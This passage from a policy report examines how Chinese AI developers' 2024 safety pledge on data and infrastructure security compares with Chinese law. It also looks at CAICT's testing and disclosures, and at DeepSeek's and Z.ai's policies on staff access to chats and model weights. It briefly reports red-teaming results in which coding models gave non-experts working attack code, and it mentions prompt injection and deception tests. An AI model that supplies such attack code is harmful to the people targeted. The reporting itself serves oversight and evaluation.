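The evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI is older, from December 2025, when neither had a framework on METR's list. The Future of Life Institute does not grade them, so either could have published one in 2026 without this evidence showing it. Both joined only days before the Paris deadline, which may excuse some delay but hardly ten months. Nvidia and Magic joined on the same day, and both are on METR's list.

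Some companies outside China share this failing. Eight of the 20 signers of the Seoul Commitments were missing from METR's list, and five of those are based outside China: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Publishing a framework also does not guarantee that a company will stand by it. The 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line.

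Z.ai has since taken a step similar to what a framework would require. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its controls, and that it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

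Z.ai had reason to be careful with GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4 percent on a test of attacks against hardened software, compared with 24.4 percent for its predecessor. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which reports these scores, contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their models most capable of such attacks. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

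The delay shows that Z.ai will postpone a release over a risk it has identified. It does not replace a published framework that sets out in advance what result would make a release unacceptable. It also doesn't show how well the company guarded the weights during those two weeks, when a leak would have defeated the purpose of waiting.

### Have Chinese companies joined any later international pledge?

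The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at its AI summit on 19 February 2026. Fortune (2026) describes them as two voluntary commitments by Indian companies and global frontier developers. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists eleven participants, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and India's Sarvam AI, none of them Chinese. Time reported that China was "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

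Signing the New Delhi commitments would have made little difference to the security of model weights, because they deal with measuring how people use AI in the economy and testing systems across languages and cultures.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more relevant, since it has a chapter on safety and security. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the 2026 index, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had taken no public position on the code and had not submitted reports under the G7's voluntary scheme for disclosing safety practices, though none of the three is based in a G7 country.

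Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The index found no other signature from the leadership of the nine companies it grades. However, the letter places no security obligations on Z.ai.

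## What did Chinese law already require of the signatories?

Chinese law already required most of what Commitments III and IV promise about data and infrastructure. Companies in China, signatories or not, have to control access to data, encrypt it and report serious leaks. The law is stricter than the commitments in some respects, since it also requires companies to keep logs and tell users about a leak. But it contains few rules on what people with authorised access may do with an unreleased model.

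### Access control, encryption and logs

The oldest of these duties come from the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017 and covers networks in mainland China. Article 23, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), requires network operators to prevent unauthorised access and protect data against leaks, theft and tampering. Operators must name people responsible for cybersecurity, take technical measures against intrusions, back up important data and use encryption.

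Article 23 also requires operators to monitor and record network operations and security incidents, and to keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The pledge contains no promise about logs. The logs required by law may not be enough to catch an insider, because they might show only that an employee's computer connected to a server. Article 23 does not explicitly require a record of each chat an employee opened or each copy of a model file.

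Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that they added an article on AI and raised the fines. The new article commits the state to support AI research and computing power and to strengthen risk monitoring, but it gives companies no specific duty. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* also concludes that network operators' obligations stayed the same.

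The graded protection scheme (等级保护) determines how much protection a system needs, using five grades based on the harm a successful attack would do. The grades range from harm only to the rights and interests of individuals and organisations (grade one) to an exceptionally severe threat to national security (grade five). Under the draft rules in AppInChina's *Regulations on Levels of Cyber Security Protection (Draft for Solicitation of Comments)*, operators file their grades with the authorities, undergo assessments and inspect themselves. The scheme gives little weight to commercial value, so a company might put a cluster holding its best model in a low grade if it thought a theft would hurt only its own business.

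The Personal Information Protection Law comes closest to a rule about employees. Article 51, in the translation by China Justice Observer, requires companies to "reasonably" determine what those who process personal information are authorised to do, and to train them regularly. Companies must also prevent unauthorised access and use security measures such as encryption.

If a support engineer read a neighbour's chats, the company could argue that the Chinese wording of the pledge allowed it because the engineer's account had permission to open them. Under Article 51, the company would also have to justify giving a support engineer such broad permission. If the neighbour sued for damages, Article 69 would make the company liable unless it could prove that it was not at fault.

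The Network Data Security Management Regulations are the most explicit about access control. Article 9 requires "encryption, backup, access control and security authentication", in Sabio's translation (*Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, 2024). The government published the regulations in September 2024, and they took effect on 1 January 2025, eight days after the companies signed the pledge. So when signatories promised to encrypt operational data and control access to it, a published regulation was about to require them to do so.

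The regulations also specify how senior the person in charge of security must be, which Commitment I does not. A company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people must put a member of its management team in charge of network data security. That person must have relevant knowledge and experience, and has the right to report directly to the authorities. Signatories with popular chatbots or phone apps are very likely over that threshold. The person they appoint under this rule need not be the one they name under Commitment I.

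### Reporting a leak

The signatories promised to have an incident plan but not to tell anyone about incidents. The Cybersecurity Law already requires both the plan and a report to the authorities. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company must also notify the people affected and explain what leaked, why, what harm could follow and what they can do about it. The company may skip this notice if its measures effectively prevent the harm, but the authorities can still order it to notify them.

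The network data regulations extend this beyond personal information. If an incident harms the legitimate interests of a person or an organisation, the company must promptly inform them, so a business whose uploaded files leaked should be told too. A company that finds signs of a crime must report them to the police or the state security authorities.

Since 1 November 2025, ordinary network operators have had four hours to report a cybersecurity incident that is at least "relatively major", and operators of critical information infrastructure have had one hour, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the example of a leak of more than one million people's personal information. Operators file a full follow-up report later.

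These deadlines did not exist when researchers found DeepSeek's open database in January 2025, but the general duties to report and notify did. A theft of model weights might fall outside the example, since weights are not a list of people's details. The company would then have to report the theft only if it was serious enough on other grounds, such as the damage it caused.

Some signatories appear to have prepared for this kind of reporting. Z.ai said in a Future of Life Institute survey that it had a written emergency plan for AI safety incidents, a round-the-clock duty roster, and a protocol for contacting government agencies within 24 hours. This is the company's own account, and the measures it describes are for AI safety incidents in general, so they may not cover an ordinary data breach.

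### What a breach can cost

The pledge sets no penalty, but a company that neglects its duties under the Cybersecurity Law can receive a warning and a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. The fine is 500,000 to 2 million yuan after a large-scale data leak and can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million at the exchange rate in CSET's translation) in exceptionally severe cases. The managers and staff directly responsible can also be fined up to 1 million yuan each.

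The Personal Information Protection Law allows much larger fines in serious cases, up to 50 million yuan or five percent of the previous year's turnover. For a company the size of Alibaba or Tencent, only the turnover-based fine would be a serious financial threat. The authorities can also temporarily bar responsible individuals from senior positions.

A developer that lost its users' chats could therefore face a much larger fine than one that lost an unreleased model. That makes sense for laws meant to protect the public's data, but it means the main financial reason to guard weights is the developer's investment in them.

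### The 2023 measures and the 2025 standard

The 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English translation in AGORA) govern services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to protect users' inputs and usage records. They don't apply to a model that a company develops and uses only internally, so they don't require the company to protect the weights of an unreleased model.

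The measures also contain a reporting duty, but it mainly concerns unlawful content. Under Article 14, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, providers must remove such content, retrain or adjust their models where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. The theft of a model would not trigger this duty.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, gives more detail on how to run a generative AI service. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Many of the signatories helped draft it, including DeepSeek, Baidu, iFlytek, Ant Group, MiniMax, 01.AI and China Mobile. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard.

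Section 5.5, the part most relevant to weights, requires providers to separate the environment where they train a model from the one where they run it for users, to prevent "data leakage and improper access". Providers can use different physical servers or separate the two with software, such as virtual networks. This makes it harder for an intruder who breaks into the user-facing servers to reach the training cluster. It doesn't protect against an engineer whose job gives them access to both.

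Providers must also audit their code and development tools for security flaws, check models for backdoors, and monitor what users type for attacks such as attempts to steal data. They must back up their models and data. None of these requirements limits which employees may read or copy the weights.

The standard is far more specific about annotators, the workers who label training data. Annotators must complete training and pass an assessment before they receive authorisation, which the company must be able to suspend or revoke. The person who labels data for a task can't also review it. These are familiar controls on insiders, and a similar rule for model weights might require one engineer to request a copy and another to approve it. The standard applies them to annotation because it mainly deals with harmful content. CSET's translators mostly rendered *anquan* as "safety" because they found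 that the standard mainly covers preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage.

GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, as the T indicates, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. But according to its introduction, the standard supports the registration, testing and evaluation of generative AI services, so a company that wants to launch a public chatbot has good reason to follow it. CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models quickly.

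### The TC260 framework

TC260, the committee that produced the standard, published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, three months before the pledge. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists the theft and modification of a model's parameters among the risks of AI, and notes that this can leak business secrets. The pledge's drafters therefore had a second warning about stolen weights, besides CAICT's own.

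The framework's advice is less detailed than its warning. It advises developers to secure the training environment, including through "cybersecurity configurations and data encryption measures", and service providers to report security incidents promptly to the authorities. It gives more specific advice to organisations that use AI in key areas, such as government departments, including multi-factor authentication and proper limits on access to data. The guidelines for developers contain no equivalent advice about developers' own staff.

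The framework is guidance and carries no penalties, and the same is true of Version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer's reading of Version 2.0 suggests that the committee had shifted its attention towards dangers other than theft.

Version 1.0 also called on the authorities to guide industry associations towards self-regulation conventions that "exceed regulatory requirements". The AI Safety Commitments closely resemble such a convention and can be judged against that aim.

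### What do Commitments III and IV add?

In the table, "restated" means the law already required substantially the same thing. "Extended" means the pledge applies a general duty to a more specific problem.

| Promise | Closest legal duty | What the pledge adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Commitment III** | | |
| Protect training data | Network data regulations, Articles 9 and 19 | Restated |
| Detect poisoned training data | General duties to prevent falsified data and manage training data securely | Extended |
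| Encrypt stored operational data | Cybersecurity Law, Article 23; network data regulations, Article 9 | Restated |
| Allow access only with authorisation | The same articles; Personal Information Protection Law, Article 51 | Restated |
| Stop models unlawfully outputting secrets and private data | General duties to prevent leaks | Extended |
| **Commitment IV** | | |
| Monitor and protect systems | Cybersecurity Law, Article 23 | Restated |
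| Run regular penetration tests | Yearly security tests, for critical infrastructure only (Cybersecurity Law, Article 40) | New for most companies |
| Identify and report weaknesses | Reports to users and authorities (Cybersecurity Law, Article 24) | Restated, less strictly |
| Prepare an incident plan | Cybersecurity Law, Article 27 | Restated |
| Improve after an incident | Duty to remove the hazard (network data regulations, Article 11) | Extended |

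Penetration testing is the clearest addition to existing law. Companies with data on more than 10 million people must already carry out regular risk assessments, but they could do much of that by reviewing documents. The promise may add less in practice, because an assessment under the graded protection scheme can include a penetration test. If China Mobile's telecoms network counts as critical infrastructure, as seems likely, the company must already test it every year, so the promise adds little.

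The promises on poisoning and model outputs are useful because they address ways of attacking AI that older laws were not written to address. A company might have protected its databases well without considering that its chatbot could repeat one customer's secrets to another.

The pledge may also apply in more places than the law does. The Cybersecurity Law covers networks in mainland China, while Commitments III and IV contain no such limit. A signatory that stores foreign users' chats on a server in Singapore has arguably promised to encrypt them even where Chinese law doesn't require it.

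These are modest gains for a convention that was supposed to go beyond regulation. A company that did only what the pledge promises would not meet the legal requirements for logs, user notification and reporting deadlines.

### Does the law cover model weights?

None of these laws mentions model weights, but their definitions are broad enough to include them. The Data Security Law defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form" (DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021), and a file of model weights fits that description. The network data regulations cover electronic data that companies handle or generate through networks, which should include weights on a training cluster.

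If this is right, the legal duty to encrypt data and control access to it applies to unreleased weights. Commitment III, on the better reading, promises that protection only for operational data, so the pledge would leave out weights that the signatories must already protect by law.

The argument depends on the wording of the definitions, and a regulator might classify weights differently. A regulator who agreed would still have to decide how much protection is enough. The Data Security Law requires "corresponding" technical measures and a management system for the whole workflow, and a company could argue that ordinary passwords and a firewall met that standard.

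Stricter duties apply to "important data", whose theft or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Companies that handle it must assess their risks every year and send the authorities a report that covers access controls and how well they work. Some must also run background checks on staff in key positions. A model that is very good at hacking might meet the definition, but the authorities decide what to list in the catalogues of important data.

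### An employee who copies weights

An engineer who takes unreleased weights to a competitor would probably break several laws, even if the company had not clearly broken its pledge. The network data regulations prohibit both stealing network data and illegally providing it to others. The second prohibition matters because an engineer with permission to open the files could deny stealing them.

Under the Cybersecurity Law, the police can detain someone for up to 15 days and fine them up to 1 million yuan for stealing network data, even if the theft doesn't amount to a crime. The law then bars that person from jobs in cybersecurity management and key network operations for five years, or for life if they received a criminal penalty. The ban would not obviously stop a model developer from training models for a competitor.

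Trade secret law fits the case better. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law protects technical and commercial information that is secret and valuable, if its owner has taken steps to keep it confidential. It prohibits people from disclosing or using such information in breach of a duty of confidentiality. Serious violations are crimes under Article 219 of the Criminal Law, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

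The confidentiality condition gives companies a reason to restrict access. A developer that let every employee download its best model might struggle to convince a court that the model was a trade secret. Trade secret protection ends once a company publishes a model's weights, although unpublished versions can remain secret.

The statute's term for a trade secret is 商业秘密, the same phrase that Commitment III uses for "business secrets". Its legal meaning includes technical information, which gives some support for reading the commitment as covering weights, though the weights would still have to count as operational data.

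Employment contracts can add to these rules. The Labour Contract Law lets employers agree confidentiality terms with their staff. It also lets them bar senior managers, senior technical staff and others with confidentiality duties from joining a competitor for up to two years, if they pay monthly compensation. But these terms are optional, and a company has to notice the copying before it can enforce them.

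### An insider who uses a model with permission

The executive who uses an unreleased model to pick private investments is a harder case, because the executive hasn't copied the weights or read anyone's data. Neither the 2023 measures nor the 2025 standard applies, since both concern services offered to the public. The network data regulations require companies to prevent the illegal use of data, but they don't make private use of a model illegal.

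Company law provides a partial limit. Directors and senior managers owe their company a duty of loyalty and may not use their position for improper gain. If the company had reserved the model for research, the executive might well be in breach, and trade secret law might also apply.

But both rules protect the company's interests, and the company can waive them. If the board approved the executive's private use, or if the executive controlled the board, there might be no breach. The same would be true of a founder who used an unreleased model to gain political influence, as long as that use broke no other law.

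Chinese law has a stricter rule of this type for certain customers' data. Article 16 of the network data regulations bars a company that serves state agencies or critical infrastructure operators from accessing, keeping or using their data without their consent. A signatory that runs a ministry's cloud therefore needs the ministry's permission before its staff look at the files. No comparable rule requires a developer's executives to get outside consent before they use the company's most capable model.

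## Who checks whether the signatories keep the commitments?

The signatories mostly report on themselves, and no one is responsible for holding them to the pledge. CAICT collects companies' accounts of what they do and tests some of their models. In January 2026, it still treated checking those accounts as future work. Its tests measure how a model behaves, not who inside the company can access it.

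### The disclosure round of July 2025

Eighteen companies took part in the disclosure round. CAICT counts 43 practices in it, grouped under the six commitments, and published them on the commitments' website. Concordia AI described the entries as brief, "relatively generic" summaries of common practices, without detailed insight into individual companies.

The 43 practices from 18 companies average fewer than three per company, so the average company did not contribute a separate practice for every commitment. Several companies may share one entry, which would fit Concordia AI's description of the practices as common ones. Either way, the collection shows what the industry says it does but does not document each company separately.

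CAICT's summary gives examples of what the companies disclosed: the structure of their safety teams, their risk management plans, their risk baselines, how they attack their own models before release (red-teaming), and how they respond to infrastructure incidents. It gives no example from Commitment III, which contains the promise to encrypt operational data and control access to it, although CAICT lists data security among the subjects the disclosures covered.

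The summary also does not mention any practice that limits which employees can copy an unreleased model. This is unsurprising, since the pledge included no commitment to set such limits.

At least four of the 22 signatories published nothing in this round. CAICT and Concordia AI do not name those companies or say which companies reported which practices. If only signatories took part, at least 13 of the original 17 disclosed something, even if all five newcomers did too. A reader commenting on the article by Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was among the companies that disclosed, but CAICT's figures neither confirm this nor rule it out.

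A company that stayed out of the round did not necessarily break the pledge. Commitment V commits companies to disclosing their governance measures but does not require them to use CAICT's website, so a company could publish them in its own documents.

The round still had some value, because a company that has publicly described an incident plan will find it harder to explain handling a leak without one. But generic statements are hard to disprove. Almost any company could truthfully say that it restricts access by role. If a company said instead that 40 people could open its unreleased weights and that every copy needed a second person's approval, a former employee or an auditor could contradict it.

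### Security practices at named companies

The chapters on good practice in CAICT's January 2026 report are more specific and name several signatories. The report does not indicate whether these examples come from the disclosure round.

| Company | Practice that CAICT describes | Bearing on access |
|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | Code audits and penetration tests of its training platform, model interfaces and administration console | Looks for ways around access controls |
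| Tencent | AI Infra Guard, a scanner for AI infrastructure, and monitoring for newly found vulnerabilities | Finds flaws that could let an intruder in |
| China Mobile | Internal guidance on AI risks, including risks to infrastructure | No specific access rule described |
| Alibaba | Risk management throughout a product's life, covering personal information and model security | No specific access rule described |
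| Ant Group | Filters on its financial assistant Zhixiaobao | Concerns the assistant's answers |

The iFlytek example is the most relevant to access. The company's testers look for interfaces that accept unauthorised requests and for accounts that can do more than their permissions allow, such as a junior employee's account that can open an administrator's page. They also look for SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary input field.

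However, a penetration test of this kind shows whether someone can get around the rules, not whether the rules are strict enough. If iFlytek had given 500 engineers permission to download a model, the testers might have nothing to report, because any of those engineers could download it without breaking the rules. CAICT also gives no dates, frequency or results for the tests.

Tencent's scanner, from its Zhuque Lab, recognises 30 kinds of AI software component, identifies which training framework a machine is running, and looks for vulnerabilities. Tencent also keeps inventories of the components in AI systems so that it can tell which of them a new vulnerability affects. These tools are useful against intruders, but CAICT's report describes the scanner without covering its use inside Tencent, so it doesn't show whether Tencent runs it on every training cluster and fixes what it finds.

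CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and China Mobile, among others, for their help with the report, so some of these descriptions probably came from the companies. The descriptions are best treated as company statements that CAICT found credible enough to repeat.

### Advice without examples

Much of the report's material on access is advice. In its section on cloud security, CAICT recommends least privilege and multi-factor authentication, and tells companies to close unused network ports, install security patches promptly and restrict traffic between parts of a network. It does not name any company that takes any of these measures.

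None of the examples in the section on access control comes from a signatory. Knostic's product limits what an AI assistant reveals to each user according to what that person needs to know. CAICT's own question-answering system consults only documents the user has permission to read. For identity checks, CAICT cites OpenAI, which requires outside developers to verify their identity before using its most advanced models. All three examples concern people who use an AI system, not the staff of the company that built it.

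China Unicom, a state telecoms operator that has not signed the pledge, is the clearest example of a company looking for misuse by people with access. According to CAICT, it checks AI systems for data leaks and abuse of permissions from training to retirement. It also monitors data exports and can block suspicious ones as they happen, which might stop an engineer from copying a large model file. CAICT describes nothing comparable at a signatory.

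The signatories may still have such controls. CAICT was collecting examples for an industry guide, and a company might reasonably prefer not to disclose how it monitors its own staff. But readers cannot infer from CAICT's advice that the companies follow it.

### What CAICT's tests measure

CAICT does gather its own evidence by testing models. In April 2024 it launched the AI Safety Benchmark, which it runs through the AIIA with more than 30 organisations. The benchmark originally covered legal and ethical red lines, data security and social ethics. It uses over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read.

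The most detailed published results cover models that write code. CAICT tested 15 of them: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter.

The testers examined whether the models produced faulty code and whether people could misuse them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and that 9.5 percent of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models resisted only 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

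These results are informative about safeguards against misuse and relevant to Commitment II, the promise to test models, but they show almost nothing about the developers' internal security. All 15 models were open-source, so a tester could download them and run them on its own machines without seeing the developer's staff accounts, servers or unreleased models. A company could do well or badly in such a test regardless of how good its internal access control is.

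In another test of what a model writes, CAICT and Ant Group, a signatory, examined R1, a model from fellow signatory DeepSeek. They found that 6 percent of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. ChinAI reports that they called this a new type of content risk.

Model tests can check one part of Commitment III, the promise that models will not unlawfully output secrets, private data or uploaded documents. A tester could place an invented secret in one user's files and try to extract it from another user's account. The tester would need to use the running service, because downloaded weights do not include customers' files or the software that keeps them separate. The test would not show which employees could open the files directly.

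The benefit to the public also depends on what CAICT publishes. Most of its reported results are anonymised, so customers usually cannot tell which company's model did badly. Anonymity may help persuade companies to take part, but it removes much of the pressure a bad result would put on them.

The benchmark's coverage has varied too. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding wrote that the update for the first quarter of 2025 dealt only with hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Ding had missed the tests of coding models and later corrected the impression that the whole benchmark had shrunk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* found that the results published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and coding models, which was still narrower than the original plan.

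Version 2.0 of the benchmark, which CAICT released on 10 February 2026, adds tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, as well as tests for particular industries and for AI agents. Initial results for the first quarter covered agents that run on personal devices, many of which did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new framework.

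CAICT invited companies to register for a 2026 round of testing in June and July, to be followed by certificates and published results. Companies choose whether to enter, so those that expect a poor result may stay away. A certificate would therefore be better evidence about the product a company entered than about the company as a whole.

One test in that round comes closer to covering internal systems because it assesses the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models. It could cover who may open a project or export a finished model, but the announcement gave few details. Many companies also sell development platforms to customers, and a good result for one of those would not show that the company's own researchers work under the same restrictions.

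CAICT's priorities may partly explain why access receives so little attention. In a November 2025 report, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. According to Concordia AI, it gave data leaks by chatbots in certain industries only medium priority because it considered them likely but relatively low in severity. A company would probably rank the theft of its best unreleased model higher.

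### Plans to verify the disclosures

When CAICT presented the 2025 Framework in July 2025, it promised to work with signatories to implement the framework through "disclosure" and "test verification" (披露行动、测试验证). In its January 2026 report, CAICT still described verification as a plan. It suggested that the industry could in future use self-discipline commitments, sandbox tests and cooperation with third parties, partly to ensure that what companies disclose is true and works in practice.

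The report does not set a date, choose an auditor or identify which disclosures to check first. It cites, as an example of organised testing, a pilot in Singapore in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested under a common framework. The organisers published a report on shared problems and good practices. A similar pilot in China would clearly improve on the 2025 disclosures, even if its public report left out company names.

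A sandbox is an isolated environment in which testers can try out a system safely. It is suited to testing a model's behaviour, but it doesn't contain the company's real staff accounts and permissions, so sandbox tests may not show much about employee access. To check that, a third party would have to go into the company, compare the list of people who can reach a model with the list of people who need to, and look through the logs. It could also ask an employee to try copying a harmless test file, to see whether anyone noticed.

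Other CAICT projects might support such work. The industry standard it is developing on AI risk management sets requirements for a company's organisation and procedures, so an assessor could use it to examine the company instead of a single model. CAICT's vulnerability database is meant to take reports from security firms and independent "white hat" researchers. This would give outsiders a way to report problems, which the pledge does not, though they are more likely to find an exposed server than an employee with too much access.

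CAICT's independence would also be open to question. It wrote the pledge, and it relies on companies to join its tests and contribute to its reports. These ties give it access that a foreign auditor would struggle to get, but also a reason to present the pledge as a success. When it announced the 2025 Framework, CAICT reported that foreign participants had highly praised the companies' voluntary commitments. Publishing the test methods and the failures would do a lot to answer this concern.

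### The dispute over follow-through

Elmgren and colleagues argued in October 2025 that compliance would be a key indicator of how concerned China is about AI safety. They were doubtful about compliance because the Seoul promises had not been kept and DeepSeek was absent from the "second round" of Chinese commitments. CnAISDA, the network behind that round, had no staff or budget of its own, and they considered it more a platform for international engagement than a system of supervision.

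The reader who replied that this round was only a follow-up "work plan" called the article "highly misleading". They added that in July 2025, seven months after signing the original pledge, DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed how they had already implemented it.

The commenter is right that an article asking whether Chinese companies follow through should have mentioned that 18 of them had published something on the subject three months earlier. CAICT's announcement also somewhat supports the idea of a work plan, since it presents disclosure and testing as the next steps.

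The 2025 Framework nevertheless consists of seven commitments and calls itself a code of conduct, so "work plan" is an odd description of it. But CnAISDA's members issued it, not the companies, so DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that the company had lost interest in its earlier promise.

The comment is least convincing where it treats disclosure as proof of implementation. A company that describes its incident plan tells the public that it has one, but the description doesn't let outsiders see the plan or watch the company use it. The entries are also worded generically, which makes them even weaker evidence.

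The evidence in the article is also indirect. The unkept Seoul promises are a good reason not to take the same companies' other promises on trust, but they are weak evidence of whether Tencent encrypts its users' files or iFlytek limits access to its training platform. Neither the doubters' evidence nor the disclosures show whether the companies kept the pledge on those points.

### Was there a second round, or any penalty, in 2026?

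There is no sign of a second disclosure round. CAICT's January 2026 report mentions only the July 2025 round, and no headline in Concordia AI's newsletter from May through October 2026 announces another. CAICT could have added entries to its website with few people noticing, but a new round as large as the first would probably have been reported.

There is also no sign that the AIIA or CAICT has punished a signatory. The alliance could presumably remove a company from the list or criticise it publicly. But DeepSeek was still listed six months after researchers found its open database, and the number of signatories had not fallen by January 2026.

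The alliance seems to have enough organisational capacity. It had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups by its 2026 plenary, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards. In 2025 it held 223 events and produced 58 technical specifications and several testing frameworks. Auditing 22 companies would not be a large task compared with this work, though it would require different skills and, above all, the companies' consent.

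Concordia AI reports that in 2026, after the AI agent OpenClaw spread rapidly in China, the AIIA collected good security practices from cloud providers and ran security tests. Several signatories sell cloud services, so this work may have covered some of their infrastructure. But it was meant to make customers' agents safer, not to check whether the providers had kept their 2024 promises.

Meanwhile, industry bodies kept producing new pledges. Thirteen companies signed AIIA-led commitments on agent safety in early February. The China Internet Association released the July pact on agents and personal data and, at about the same time, a separate pact on mini-programs, the small apps that run inside larger ones. Tencent, Ant Group and Baidu signed the mini-program pact, TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports. CAICT and its partners added their convention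 on agents in November.

New pledges can fill gaps, such as the one left when the 2025 Framework dropped its predecessor's reference to agents. But they also let companies make more promises before anyone has checked whether they kept the old ones.

The government enforces its own AI rules on a larger scale. In July 2026 China's internet regulator announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules and removed over six million items of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The campaign did not enforce the pledge, and its figures cover products and online content, not who inside a developer can open users' chats or copy an unreleased model.

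## What do the firms' own documents say about employee access?

DeepSeek and Z.ai have published information about how they protect data or monitor their models, but neither has said which employees may read users' chats or copy unreleased weights. Z.ai has disclosed more, telling the Future of Life Institute in a 2026 survey that it logs and analyses its employees' use of its models. In its privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) promises security measures for personal data, but only in general terms.

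| Question | DeepSeek (published policies) | Z.ai (survey answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see user data? | Group companies and service providers, with no staff roles specified | Not covered |
| Who may reach unreleased weights? | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Does the company log and review internal use? | Nothing found | Yes, for models that many teams can use; it keeps logs for at least 30 days |
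| Does any sensitive action need a second approver? | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Can staff report abuse through a set channel? | Nothing found | No answer |

"Nothing found" does not mean that a company has no such rule, since it may have one that it has not published.

DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey or its previous one, in 2025. The institute's index does not cover MiniMax, Baidu or Tencent, so it has no comparable answers from them. In 2025, after an incident, Baidu stated that its employees had no permission to access user data.

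### Who can read DeepSeek users' chats?

DeepSeek's privacy policy, last updated on 10 February 2026, names Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. as the company that provides the service and controls users' data. A different company, DeepSeek's Beijing entity, signed the AI Safety Commitments, so Commitment III, read literally, may not bind the company that controls the chats. The Beijing company could be one of the group entities that process user data, but the policy does not list them.

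An employee with broad access could see a great deal of user data. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, by the Stanford University research centre CRFM, quotes the policy's list of what DeepSeek collects, which includes prompts, uploaded files, chat history, email addresses, phone numbers, approximate locations and payment records. DeepSeek keeps what users type for as long as they have an account, although they can delete their chat history.

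The policy lets DeepSeek's group companies process this data "as necessary" for certain functions, including storage, security, customer support, research and model training. People in many departments could therefore have a reason to see users' data.

The policy sets a slightly clearer limit for outside service providers, who may access personal data "only in the course of performing their duties to us". It contains no matching sentence about DeepSeek's own employees.

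DeepSeek's privacy policy has a supplement for users in Europe that lists the purposes for which the company uses their data, such as troubleshooting, testing, research and preventing fraud. Looking up a neighbour's conversations out of curiosity would fall outside these purposes. A European user would therefore have a better argument against a support engineer who did this under the privacy policy than under the Chinese wording of Commitment III, which requires only that access be authorised.

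In the policy's security section, the company promises "commercially reasonable technical, administrative, and physical security measures" against unauthorised access, theft and disclosure. The section does not mention encryption or access control, the two measures that signatories specifically promised for operational data in Commitment III. The phrase "commercially reasonable" also lets the company weigh a safeguard's cost against its benefit.

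DeepSeek used nearly the same sentence in the February 2025 edition of the policy, a month after researchers found its open database. A year later, the sentence was no more specific. Companies often keep such wording general for legal reasons, so users cannot tell from the policy whether DeepSeek's security improved.

The policy also excludes apps that other developers build on DeepSeek's platform. Those developers have to tell their own users how they handle personal data, but they may not know which DeepSeek employees can read the messages that pass through the company's servers.

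### What happens to chats that DeepSeek uses for training?

DeepSeek gives more detail about the chats it reuses to train models. In an account of its training methods, it explains that after a model's initial training, it trains the model further on question-and-answer pairs. Its research team produces these pairs, and a small portion may draw on what users typed, though users can opt out.

If DeepSeek uses a chat, it promises "secure encryption, strict de-identification, and anonymization" so that nobody can link it to a person. DeepSeek also says it takes measures to keep personal information out of other users' answers. This is similar to the promise in Commitment III that models will not unlawfully output private data.

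These measures protect a user's identity better than they protect a secret. If a user pastes their employer's unpublished design into a chat, removing the user's name would not make the design less valuable to a competitor. It is also unclear from the account whether software or a person removes the personal details. If a person does, they would see the original chat.

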